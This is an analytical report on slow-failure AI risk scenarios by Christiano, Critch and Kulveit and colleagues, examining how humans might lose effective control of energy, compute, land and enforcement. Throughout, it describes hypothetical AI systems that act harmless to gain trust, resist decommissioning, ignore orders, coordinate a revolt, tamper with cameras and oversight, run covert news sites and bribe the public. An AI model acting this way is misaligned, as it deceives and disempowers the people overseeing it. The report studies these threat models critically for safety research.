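# How stories of slow AI failure assume humans lose control of energy, compute, land and enforcement

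## What slow-failure stories are, and which levers humans hold

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often work with scenarios, step-by-step accounts of how people might lose control of their future to machines. In the best-known kind, the sudden takeover, one very capable system, or several acting together, surprises its builders and quickly gains an advantage that nobody can undo. In a slow-failure story, humans instead lose control to AI over years, through ordinary economic and political processes. Firms automate because their rivals do, governments buy systems that their own officials cannot understand, and investors earn good returns throughout.

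Four works show the range of slow-failure stories. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes institutions that chase measurable targets and leaders whose orders stop working. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from outside. Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in April 2021, in which people could shut the machines down but would lose too much by doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people, and may stop serving them once that dependence ends.

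A slow-failure story is about how control changes hands, whereas the speed of AI "takeoff" is a measure of technical progress. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord described takeoff speed as the time between the first roughly human-level AI and AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost all areas. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Slow takeoff and slow failure usually go together, but Critch also tells a version of his economic story that takes little more than a year, and he asks readers not to fix on the speed. Christiano puts his 2021 story somewhere between three and thirty years and centres it on three, which is short by historical standards. Both of Christiano's accounts also allow for an abrupt end after a long period in which things seemed to be going well.

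Slow-failure stories also differ in how they end. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a slow failure without a collapse, in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over their civilisation's direction. The paper counts this outcome only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. A country that hands its tax office to software but could take it back would not qualify.

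A story of slow AI failure has to explain why people don't use the power they already have. In a sudden takeover they have no time to respond, but in a slow one they begin by owning the land, running the power stations and commanding the army, and they keep all of it for years while events grow visibly strange. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raised a version of this objection against Kasirzadeh and against Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that both show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that both count only the feedback that makes matters worse. That is a little too broad, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they reply that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. But they never follow an organised opposition from its first demands to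 its defeat, which is where a reader would want to see people try to use the power stations and the army.

### Proxies, misalignment and influence-seeking

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Engineers choose a measure of success, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system to score better on it, so nobody writes the behaviour by hand. The measure may be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, as reported crime is for actual crime. *What failure looks like* gives that example and another that bears directly on the levers humans hold, wealth on paper as a proxy for effective control over resources. A proxy and its goal improve together under light pressure, as when a police force lowers the number of reported burglaries by preventing burglaries. Under heavy pressure they diverge, because the force can also lower the number by discouraging people from reporting.

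A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people concerned want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the term to whole economies and states as well as to software, so an economy can be misaligned even if every program in it follows its instructions exactly. They do not claim that a system is just because it satisfies human wants.

A system is influence-seeking if it tends to gain and keep power, including military power, whatever its final goal. It need not be malicious, and Christiano offers corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as everyday examples. He worries that an influence-seeking system has an excellent reason to score well in training, since good scores lead people to trust it with more. People therefore cannot use a high score to tell it apart from a system that simply does its job. He says he does not know how often training would produce such systems.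 Misalignment does not require them either, and Kulveit and colleagues make their whole argument without any coordinated grab for power. For the people holding the levers, proxy-chasing mostly makes the information they act on less reliable, while influence-seeking gives the machines a reason to resist once somebody does act.

### The four levers

In this report, a lever is anything that humans can withhold, redirect or use to stop organisations run by AI. Energy covers power stations, the grid and fuel. Compute is the chips and data centres that AI systems train and run on. Land includes building sites and the farmland that feeds people. Enforcement is the power of courts, regulators, police and armies to carry out a decision despite resistance.

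Energy, compute and land are inputs. The robot manufacturers in Critch's post can build almost anything, but they still need materials, a place to build, some 3D printers to start with, and electricity. Enforcement is different because it puts decisions about inputs into effect.

None of the four writings groups the levers this way or gives them equal space. *What failure looks like* discusses police, bureaucracies and armies at length, but not land or the electricity supply. Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss how land and energy might become too expensive for humans, and spend longer on the security forces. In Christiano's 2021 story, solar farms, chip factories and computing clusters go up everywhere, but the story focuses on what people can still find out about them.

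Humans can hold a lever nominally or effectively. Nominal control is legal title or formal authority over something, whether or not anyone carries out the holder's orders. Effective control is the ability to change what happens to it. Christiano uses this distinction in 2019 when he imagines leaders who keep their nominal authority over institutions that no longer respond, and Kulveit and colleagues use it when they describe citizens who nominally hold sovereignty while AI systems do much of the work of drafting and applying the law. Someone can have either kind of control without the other. For example, a pension fund that owns shares in a power station can't switch it off, but the night-shift operator can, without owning any of it.

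Effective control also comes in degrees. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They note that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another, and that humans can lose it without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough.

### One data centre

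Suppose a data centre runs the AI systems that manage a large group of companies, and a government wants it to stop. The government, or people it can instruct, can take four actions.

| Act | Who could do it | How soon it takes effect | What it leans on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Grid operator, electricity supplier, a crew at the substation | Minutes, or longer if the site has its own generators | People or control software that obey the order |
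| Stop the chip supply | Chip makers, shippers, customs officers | Months or years, since installed chips go on working | Knowing who the real buyer is; willingness to lose the sale |
| Revoke the site | Landlord, planning authority, court | As long as the legal process takes | A ground in law, and officers who will evict |
| Seize the building | Police or army | Hours, if nobody resists | More force than the site's defenders have |

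Every one of these acts calls on the same four things in some measure: knowledge, willingness, obedience and force.

The government has to know that a particular data centre matters and what runs inside it. In Christiano's 2021 story, people can eventually tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another machine-learning system. A data centre is even harder to judge from outside because no physical products leave it, and its work may also move to another building overnight. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives a reason to expect this to get worse. People who deploy an AI system now often have to understand the field in which it will work, but AI may take over that task.

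The government also has to be willing to shut the machines down. It may be reluctant if they run hospital supplies and half the country's payroll, or if a rival state is running similar machines and doesn't intend to stop.

If a government is willing to cut the power, its order must pass from a minister to a regulator, a grid company and then a control room, and any of these links might be automated. Critch lists utilities among the sectors where mostly automated companies trade with one another, so the utility that receives the order could belong to the same network of companies as the customer it is told to cut off. Human links can fail too, because people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues count the ability of soldiers and police to refuse as one of the things that tie a government to its people. A ruler who replaces them with machines escapes that check, but then depends on the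 machines to obey every order, including the order to switch them off.

If the operator ignores the disconnection notice, starts the generators and locks the doors, somebody has to enter by force. Critch describes the companies' facilities in his story as "well-defended", but doesn't say who defends them or with what.

### Five ways a lever can fail

Take away knowledge, willingness, obedience or superior force, and the attempt to stop the data centre fails. One more failure can come before any of these, because the people concerned may no longer own anything to withhold. That makes five:

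1. The holders of the lever cannot see what to stop. They have the switch and do not know which building to turn off, or every report that reaches them says that all is well.
2. Stopping costs too much. They know which building it is, and closing it would wreck the economy or leave the country exposed to a rival.
3. Nobody carries out the orders. The minister signs, and the grid's control software or the officers at the gate do something else.
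4. The resource has gone to someone else. Its human owners sold the site, or AI-run companies outbid everyone for the electricity.
5. The other side resists by force, and wins.

The list is a reading aid and isn't taken from any of the four writings. A single story usually combines several of the failures. The list is useful mainly because the failures call for different remedies. Better inspection helps people who can't see what is happening, but not people who can't bear the losses from stopping. An agreement among rivals to stop together reduces what each would lose, but it won't ensure that an order to a control room is carried out.

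Chin and colleagues offer a partial check on this list, because they drew theirs from control theory and the study of management. They say control requires the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and parts of the system whose goals fit the whole. In these terms, blindness is a failure of sensing. Ignored orders mean that intervention has failed or that the goals of some parts no longer fit the whole. Defeat by force is a lack of capacity.

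A government that could close the data centre but decides the damage would be too great is a less clear case. It has ranked one goal above another, as governments do every day, and it is debatable whether that counts as losing control. Under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the country has a realistic way back while it can still bear the damage. If closing the data centre would mean defeat by a rival that kept its own machines running, the way back is mostly theoretical. The damage is also likely to grow, since each year of delay leaves more of the economy depending on the building. The prospect of damage is therefore best understood as a cause of delay, which gives the other failures time to set in.

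### Why the levers stand or fall together

Human control of land and power stations depends on enforcement, so owning them would offer little protection if the army became unreliable. Owners rely on courts to side with them and on officers to remove anyone who refuses to leave. If a data centre's landlord could find no one to carry out an eviction, the tenant could stay and decide whether to pay rent. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2018 warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that competition with AI might leave humans too weak to preserve property rights. If that happened, human ownership of everything else would lose its value at the same time.

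Enforcement in turn depends on the other levers, because police need fuel and communications, and automated police need compute. Before a government sends automated police to close a data centre, it should check whether those police run on that data centre. In Christiano's 2021 story, AI systems maintain the arrangements that should prevent anyone from building up a private army.

People can also lose what they own while the law is fully enforced. Courts that uphold every contract protect whoever holds the title, including an AI-run company that paid full price. Kulveit and colleagues worry that land and energy could be lost in this lawful way. If AI systems can use a resource more productively than people can, there will be economic pressure to hand it over, one sale at a time. Enforcement could help only if the law restricted such sales beforehand or the state took the land back afterwards,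 and either would require a government willing to bear the cost.

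## What Failure Looks Like (2019): officials whose orders stop working

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes two ways leaders can lose the officials and officers who carry out their decisions. In Part I, institutions keep working, but towards measurable targets that have drifted from what people want. In Part II, AI systems that seek influence stop obeying. Both assume that people haven't solved "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their makers want, and that firms and governments use AI widely anyway. Christiano wrote in the comments that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he wasn't predicting either failure.

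### Part I: owners, police and legislators

Anyone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Christiano argues that machine learning will speed up persuasion far more than this kind of help, and that the same gap exists in business, policing and politics. In his scenario, human reasoning about what future to aim for slowly loses influence to methods refined by trial and error.

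Christiano writes that investors will "own" (his quotation marks) shares in increasingly profitable companies. When they try to use their profits to affect the world, their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Suppose a pension fund owns part of an electricity company and wants it to stop supplying a certain data centre. The fund's managers might vote for the change, read a report confirming it, and never learn that the company still supplies the centre. The fund would still own its shares but would have lost effective control. Christiano doesn't say whether an investor who saw through the advisers could still sack the board. The story is incomplete without an answer, because many investors already distrust their advisers.

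*What Failure Looks Like* also describes police forces that pursue low complaint figures and eventually hide their own failures and coerce citizens. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives a human precedent in CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, but officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40 per cent.

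Clarke adds that people caught the CompStat tampering because outsiders can look into most human institutions, and that tampering by machine-learning systems might be harder to catch. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah partly disagreed in a comment under Clarke's post. He wrote that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing one officer with one system wouldn't necessarily make a department more opaque, though replacing the whole department with a single system probably would.

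Legislators in Christiano's story pass laws that seem to address real problems, while the process that produces the laws weakens everyone's ability to perceive problems. For a while people notice such failures, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. Then this work becomes too complicated for unaided humans, so they automate it too, and the automated overseers pursue measurable goals of their own. In the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at reform.

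In the post, Christiano spends only one sentence on states that try to stop, saying they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Such a state still controls its police, power stations and land, and loses only its position relative to states that carried on. The argument therefore depends on rivalry between states, and Christiano doesn't discuss whether the major powers could agree to stop together.

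He does explain why they might not want to. People really do get richer for a while, and looking prosperous is one of the automated economy's goals. Many citizens sense that something is wrong, but their reform movements have no clear target. Educated people disagree, because what is happening looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and it is fair to ask whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

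### Part II: influence-seekers and the ignored order

Influence-seeking systems at first gain influence by being useful. They earn money for their owners, give policy advice good enough that people ask for more, and look as harmless as they can. Christiano calls any effort to suppress them an "immune system", and he thinks it works only while those running it understand more than the systems themselves. Once AI systems reason better than people, AI systems will have to run the immune system, and training may have made them influence-seeking too.

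Some failures happen in the open. An automated company may run off with the money, or a law enforcement system may start seizing resources and defending itself when people try to decommission it. Christiano doubts that such scandals would prompt governments to fix the underlying problem, because a real remedy could be expensive and people may wait for a clear warning before paying for it. If they are good at stamping out small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

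In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes how correcting small failures could make things worse. Suppose an AI system wrecks the server it runs on, and engineers train its successors on that example of what not to do. The successors may learn to behave well, or they may learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people can catch and correct, in which case the next failure will be larger. He says it is unclear which they would learn.

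The turning point in Part II comes when society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. An influence-seeking system does best by cooperating with human institutions until that point, and afterwards by securing its place in whatever follows the breakdown. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few systems to fail, which pushes others into conditions unlike those in their training, and more failures follow, both among those systems and among frightened people.

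The post barely explains why the systems would fail together, but Christiano does so in his talk by comparing the situation to a coup. Each AI system has reason to behave as long as it expects the rest to behave, because they would oppose it or alert people if it misbehaved. If it expects the rest to revolt, it has reason to join in. A war could shift the systems from the first expectation to the second by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. The argument depends on the most advanced systems having similar faults because they were trained in similar ways. Christiano told his audience that his conclusions were speculative, and that he put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than very high.

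He also allows for an ending with no visible catastrophe. As police forces, bureaucracies and armies automate, human control over them comes to depend on a complicated system. One day military leaders give an order and find it ignored. They panic and respond forcefully, but the response may run into the same problem. Imagine a general who tells a drone unit to surround a data centre. When the unit doesn't move, she orders the military police to arrest its commander, but the software that dispatches them doesn't pass on the order.

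This ending depends heavily on how much of the army is still human. A general who commands ten thousand human soldiers by radio could still send them to the data centre. Christiano doesn't say how far automation must have gone before officials have no other way to enforce an ignored order, or why no government kept human troops in reserve for this situation. Kulveit and colleagues later gave a fuller account of why rulers might replace their soldiers and police.

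### Energy, compute and land

Almost everything in the post that bears on the four levers concerns enforcement.

| Lever | What Christiano states in the 2019 post | What his account implies | What he leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Police serve complaint figures; a law enforcement system may seize resources; armies may ignore orders | Owners can't rely on police to protect their property | How many soldiers and officers are still human |
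| Energy | Nothing specific | Shareholders in power companies get false reports, like other investors | Who operates the grid, and whether anyone could cut the supply |
| Compute | Nothing about chips or data centres | As for energy | Whether people could switch off the hardware |
| Land | Nothing | A title is worth as much as the force behind it | Who buys land, and where people's food comes from |

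A reader of *What failure looks like* could fairly ask why the general doesn't send an engineer to the substation. Christiano partly answers this in his talk, which says much more about the physical world than the post does. In the talk's scenario, AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, operate much of the critical infrastructure, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. They would also handle normal law enforcement, and they would fight any war because decisions in a conflict come too fast for people. The engineer might reach the substation and find that another AI system controls the switchgear, or that no human knows which line feeds the building.

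An audience member pointed out that people already depend on machines in this way, since a large share of humanity might die if the power grid failed today. Christiano accepted that this was plausible, but said his argument concerned one class of machines, AI systems produced by similar methods. At the time of the talk, he thought people would probably be all right even if every system trained with deep learning turned on them at once. The danger he describes grows with the number of essential jobs people hand to such systems, so people could limit it by keeping some of those jobs. In the post, he says a large-scale effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines might be very expensive.

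### The exchange with Carl Shulman

In March 2019 the news site Vox presented Christiano's scenario as one of human irrelevance, in which machines that are good at persuading people keep giving them advice. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued in the comments under *What failure looks like* that Christiano's wording invited this reading. Shulman said the wording obscured that AI systems would end up controlling or creating military power, and would then dispossess people who could no longer fight back even if they united.

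Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military as a central example, and he conceded that the word probably gave people the wrong idea. He also accepted that robot armies are an important part of Part II, and that "lots of obvious destruction", his phrase for how it ends, was an understatement. He still thought his description of orders being ignored was basically accurate.

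Christiano kept his position on Part I, writing that robot armies are not a short-term concern there because people can probably build systems that really do avoid killing. Engineers might, for example, train a system to choose actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. When society has gone wrong in Part I, the videos still look fine, and the trouble lies in facts too complicated for people to follow. Shulman objected that such a system could tamper with the cameras, a danger that Christiano had already written about and that appears again in his 2021 story. Christiano replied that this would happen eventually, but late, since most plans for corrupting a camera involve steps that a weaker AI could recognise and report.

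The two also differed over what to emphasise about a war. Christiano thought failure would come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. He thought stressing the robot army might lead readers to conclude that unity and stability would save them, when these would only buy time. Shulman answered that humanity isn't united in practice, which lets AI systems act sooner, and that in either case AI ends up controlling the means of coercive force. He wanted readers to understand that end state as well as the route to it.

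The exchange makes clear that by the end of Part II humans can no longer compel anyone, and that they find this out when an order is ignored. Part I is quite different. Christiano says no robot army stands in the way at that stage, so an ordinary human army could presumably still close the data centres. Human leaders don't use it because they don't know that they should, or because they fear falling behind. Christiano also said that a robot takeover might follow Part I within about a year, because technical progress would be so fast by then, and that the post was misleading in so far as it suggested a long decline.

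It is unclear how AI systems would come to hold the weapons. Governments might willingly hand over their armies, AI systems might build their own forces, or people might fight on their side. In the post, Christiano expects many humans would sympathise with AI systems in a conflict. The outcome might also differ between countries. Shulman thought mixed outcomes would usually be unstable, but he could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's robot army stayed under human control.

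### Do more capable agents take everything?

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the story on different grounds. Economists call someone who delegates a task the "principal" and whoever does it the "agent". An agent who knows things the principal can't check may earn more than the minimum needed to hire them, and the surplus is an "agency rent". For example, a landlord who can't watch her caretaker may pay him above the going rate so that he has a job worth keeping. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read Christiano as claiming that AI agents would extract rents so large that people would end up far worse off than if they had never hired the agents.

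Hanson found nothing in the large literature on agency to support this. He thought it plausible that rents grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so that people who get twice as much done also lose about twice as much to their agents. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but they have not found that cleverness does so, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needed help running the kingdom would do worse by choosing from a more capable pool of advisers.

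Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which AI agents keep 10 as rent and humans keep 90. The economy then grows to 1,000. If rents grow in proportion, the agents take 100 and humans take 900, ten times what they had. Humans would end up poorer than they began only if the agents took more than 910.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put the objection to Christiano, who said that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. Ordinary rents make AI systems collectively richer, which gives humans a rival they didn't have before. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Without conflict, humans lose only in relative terms, but he still counts that as a loss because people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their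 present wealth.

In the invented economy, humans might invest 45 of their 900 and spend the rest. If the AI systems invested their entire 100, they would own more than two-thirds of the new capital each year, despite earning only a tenth of the income. A limited rent can therefore shift control of power stations and land, provided that AI systems can keep what they earn. This is a big condition because, as Carlier and Davidson note, humans will own the AI systems at first, and a system that people switch off after each task can't easily save. They also suggest that an AI agent might take its rent as compute instead of money. If engineers can't tell how much computing time a job needs, the system can use the excess for its own purposes.

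Christiano's reply brings him closer to Hanson than the tone of the dispute suggests. Hanson had already mentioned, as a well-known concern, that useful AI systems might earn, save and eventually control most capital, but he didn't think this was what Christiano feared. Their main remaining difference is over conflict. If AI systems grow rich and then fight, or compete with people for scarce resources, humans can lose in absolute terms too. Carlier and Davidson point out that agency models measure how much an agent can extract from its task, but not what it does with the money afterwards. For example, the models would show no unusual rent if an employee bought a gun with his wages and shot his employer.

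Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, countered Hanson's example of a young monarch with Edward V of England, whose protector Richard III deposed him and probably had him killed, and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. He argued that advisers betray rulers when they can get away with it, and that economists find modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish betrayal. A commenter replied that the list proves little by itself because advisers have overthrown adult rulers too, and that only a higher rate among child rulers would show that a wide gap in ability makes overthrow more likely.

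Even so, Armstrong found the assumption that matters most for the levers, which is that a court will enforce the contract. Most agency models assume this. Carlier and Davidson defend the assumption for AI systems of roughly human ability, and for a world in which other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They add that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would promptly notice and stop using them. This is a weak answer to Christiano because it assumes that people can see the breach and are able to stop, and people lose both abilities in Part I.

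Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The literature has therefore barely examined the case in dispute, which limits what either side can claim. Carlier and Davidson also expect competition to hold rents down, because AI systems are easy to copy and a principal can choose among many. Competition would hold rents down less if the copies coordinated, which is the danger Christiano describes in his talk.

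The economic framing is still in use. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to AI agents that deceive people in pursuit of hidden goals, and calls the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did "agency loss". The framing helps describe a disobedient agent, but whether anyone can dismiss an agent that has grown rich still depends on enforcement.

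### Why people might not be able to go back

If humans remain wealthy and the machines haven't yet attacked, people might still change their minds and take control back. Clarke asks what would prevent this in Part I and describes five mechanisms. Any firm or government that gives up AI alone loses out to its competitors. Those who profit from AI lobby against restrictions. When the figures look good, people find it hard to agree that anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the systems, and the systems themselves oppose any correction. Clarke thinks the last two are what could turn a delay into a permanent loss, and Shah agreed that they matter most.

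Clarke illustrates dependence by imagining research proving that using electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but they probably wouldn't give up electricity, because that would destabilise society. With AI, people would also lose skills. If AI systems do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, countries will close most of their medical and law schools, and after a generation few people will be able to take the work back.

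How the systems might oppose correction depends on how general they are. Clarke describes an automated police service whose only goal is to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it has no reason to run a long campaign persuading the public that complaining is useless. A more general system could do much more, such as dividing its opponents or cutting funds for research into alternatives. Of Clarke's five mechanisms, opposition to correction most clearly requires AI systems that plan ahead and resist, which makes Part I resemble Part II.

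Clarke's best historical parallel is the Māori sale of land for guns. Māori were the only people in New Zealand in 1769. Each tribe gained by selling land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered devastating losses in the Musket Wars, so staying out of the trade was dangerous. In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. They later broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land under an 1863 act, and went to war with Māori. Shah thought the parallel was surprisingly close.

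The sales show how people can give up a means of control piece by piece, with every seller better off at the time and no seller able to stop the process alone. The comparison fits less well in another respect, because the British had a state and an army overseas that Māori had never controlled, whereas AI systems start out on hardware that people own, in buildings they can enter. Whether people could still enter those buildings would depend on how many decades they waited. Shah expects the last chance to prevent failure to come while AI systems are replacing individual workers, and thinks it is probably far too late once they have replaced whole institutions. Governments would therefore have to act while the economy was booming and most of their officials saw no emergency.

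## The Production Web (2021): companies that supply one another

Christiano wrote little about power stations or land in his 2019 post, but both are central to the story Critch published on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch describes a production web, a network of automated companies that supply one another. He gives four versions of how such a web might form, numbered 1a to 1d. Humanity dies out in all of them, and no single person, company or machine is the cause.

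### From management software to a closed circle of trade

In Version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and technology companies turn it into "management assistants" that study a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and settle conflicts between colleagues without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind.

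At this step, owners keep their property but lose the people who used to carry out their decisions. For example, the shareholders of an electricity company still own its power stations, but the manager who would have phoned the control room is gone. Effective control of energy and land therefore starts to weaken inside companies, long before any government tries to shut one down.

The most automated companies close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively, and over time they form a small economy by trading with one another. Critch places this economy in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. These sectors control much of what a government would need to withhold, including building sites and electricity. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything then join the web, and human-run companies lose the power to boycott it because automated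 companies will sell whatever they refuse to, such as steel.

Critch doesn't discuss the limits of this independence. The web needs nothing from other companies, but it still occupies land under some country's laws and relies on courts or force to keep intruders out. He doesn't mention chip makers either. The web can supply its own compute only if "almost anything" includes advanced chips, which come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. Until the robots could build such factories, a government with influence over the chip supply would still have leverage over the whole web.

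One company then adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages. These workers were a check on the companies because they could have gone on strike, leaked documents or let the police in, and paying them well to leave removes that check without resistance.

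The companies next switch to purely digital currencies, because waiting for banks run by humans wastes time. Regulators want to know how the companies produce so much so cheaply, but they find no transactions in ordinary money to audit. They can no longer follow the companies' trade, though perhaps they lose less information than Critch suggests. Bitcoin transactions are public, for example, so to hide their trade the companies would need a more private currency or a pattern of transactions too tangled to interpret. Officials could also count lorries, photograph building sites from the air and read electricity meters. The meter readings might be the first of these sources to become unreliable, because the utility that takes them is part of the production web.

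Courts fail for a different reason. American antitrust law, which limits what companies may do with market power, relies on the "consumer welfare standard", under which courts mainly consider whether a company's conduct leaves consumers worse off, usually through higher prices. The web sells many goods very cheaply, so a prosecutor cannot point to injured customers. Critch concludes that it becomes difficult or impossible to make a case for liability or harm. But a factory that drains a river or buries farmland may break planning, water and pollution laws however cheap its products are, so the story holds only if those laws fail too.

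By the end, even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. The boards still have formal authority over companies that own land and run power stations, but they have few people left inside to ask and no records they can understand.

### Versions with cautious regulators and with no managers

Version 1b changes the order so that software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. Versions 1c and 1d change more and describe in more detail what governments do.

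In 1c the banks keep up by automating themselves. Regulators also do better than in 1a, demanding regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Then some countries adopt looser rules to attract production web companies, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules either relax them or "fall behind in significance". When citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

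Version 1d, the fast one, features decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses run by software under rules written in code. To promote its new currency, a fictional company called CoinMart releases free bargaining software that anyone can use to build a DAO. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Most soon buy computing resources from human companies to experiment with ways to bargain better and earn more. Of all the versions, this one shows people giving up compute most clearly. They sell it under ordinary contracts, and each sale makes sense for the seller.

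| | Version 1a | Version 1c | Version 1d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the web | Companies that people once managed | The same, with automated banks | Software organisations with no human managers |
| What happens to oversight | Auditors lose the paper trail | Regulators demand reports, then countries compete with looser rules | Officials worry but act slowly, because the results look good |
| How the web obtains land and materials | Trade with automated property and materials firms | As in 1a | Deals with mining firms; controlling shares in real estate companies |
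| What deters a shutdown | Defences and dependence | The prospect of civil war | Gifts, favourable news, drones and fortified factories |

The DAOs try hard to keep people content. One makes a fortune on the stock market, buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies, and builds free solar-powered homes and robotic farms to feed people. It hires about 100,000 carpenters and completes 10,000 houses a day, rising to 100,000 a day by the end of the first year as robots take over the building work. Housing prices fall, so many homeowners receive free cars, yachts or new houses to deter them from calling for regulation. DAOs also secretly run news sites that publish articles reinforcing a favourable view of these changes.

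The gifts suggest that people still have some power at this stage, since buying off homeowners would be pointless if they could do no harm. People lose the land lawfully. They sell their shares at the market price and receive houses, and the DAO ends up controlling the property companies and many of the farms.

### "Pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined"

Every version of the story depends on the same sentence. People realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then the facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. Critch describes three separate obstacles, each of which would defeat a government in a different way.

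If the facilities were only pervasive, a government couldn't close them all at once, but it could close them one at a time, provided that it could find them and that the others didn't rebuild faster than it worked. In the last stage of 1d they would rebuild faster, because three DAOs put up factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its materials run out. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. No army could close them as fast as they multiplied. The slower versions contain nothing like this, and their factories presumably take months to build and need sites that somebody has to approve.

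If the facilities were only intertwined with basic needs, closing them would cut off food, electricity or medicine. A government could build replacements first. That would take years and a great deal of money, and the web's cheap goods would undercut the replacements throughout, but nobody would attack the people building them.

The claim about defence most needs explaining, and versions 1a to 1c leave open who permitted, built or armed the defences. Permission may have been easy to get, since factories normally have fences, guards and protection against hackers. The web's own construction companies could have built the defences. Arms are harder to explain, because the web's sectors include no weapons manufacturer and most states heavily restrict private weapons. Perhaps the police defend the facilities, since the facilities are lawful property and the companies have broken no law that a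 court will recognise. In that case, a government could remove much of the protection by changing the law. This would be far harder if the companies had their own drones, but the government would presumably have noticed the companies acquiring them.

In Version 1d, several DAOs pay human mining and construction companies within the first six months to supply materials for "large and well-defended facilities" and help build them. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers an agreement among all the nuclear powers to give up their nuclear weapons, and lethal autonomous drones visit some of the leaders to encourage them. The public celebrates. Later, the three factory-building DAOs divide the Earth into sectors and fortify them, chiefly against one another, though the fortifications also keep people out. Critch doesn't explain where the drones came from, or why governments with air forces of their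 own let armed machines approach their heads of state.

The three claims also become harder to reconcile over time. People hesitate to close the facilities because they need what the facilities supply. But in the next sentence the companies no longer have to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits humanity. People who get little food or power from the web lose little by attacking it, so dependence holds them back less each year. Near the end, almost the only thing stopping them is the defences, which the slow versions leave unexplained.

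### Farmland, water and oxygen

In all four versions, humans die because they gradually run out of resources that they need but machines don't. Critch's examples are arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. He gives no quantities, rates or mechanism, and some of these losses are much easier to imagine than others.

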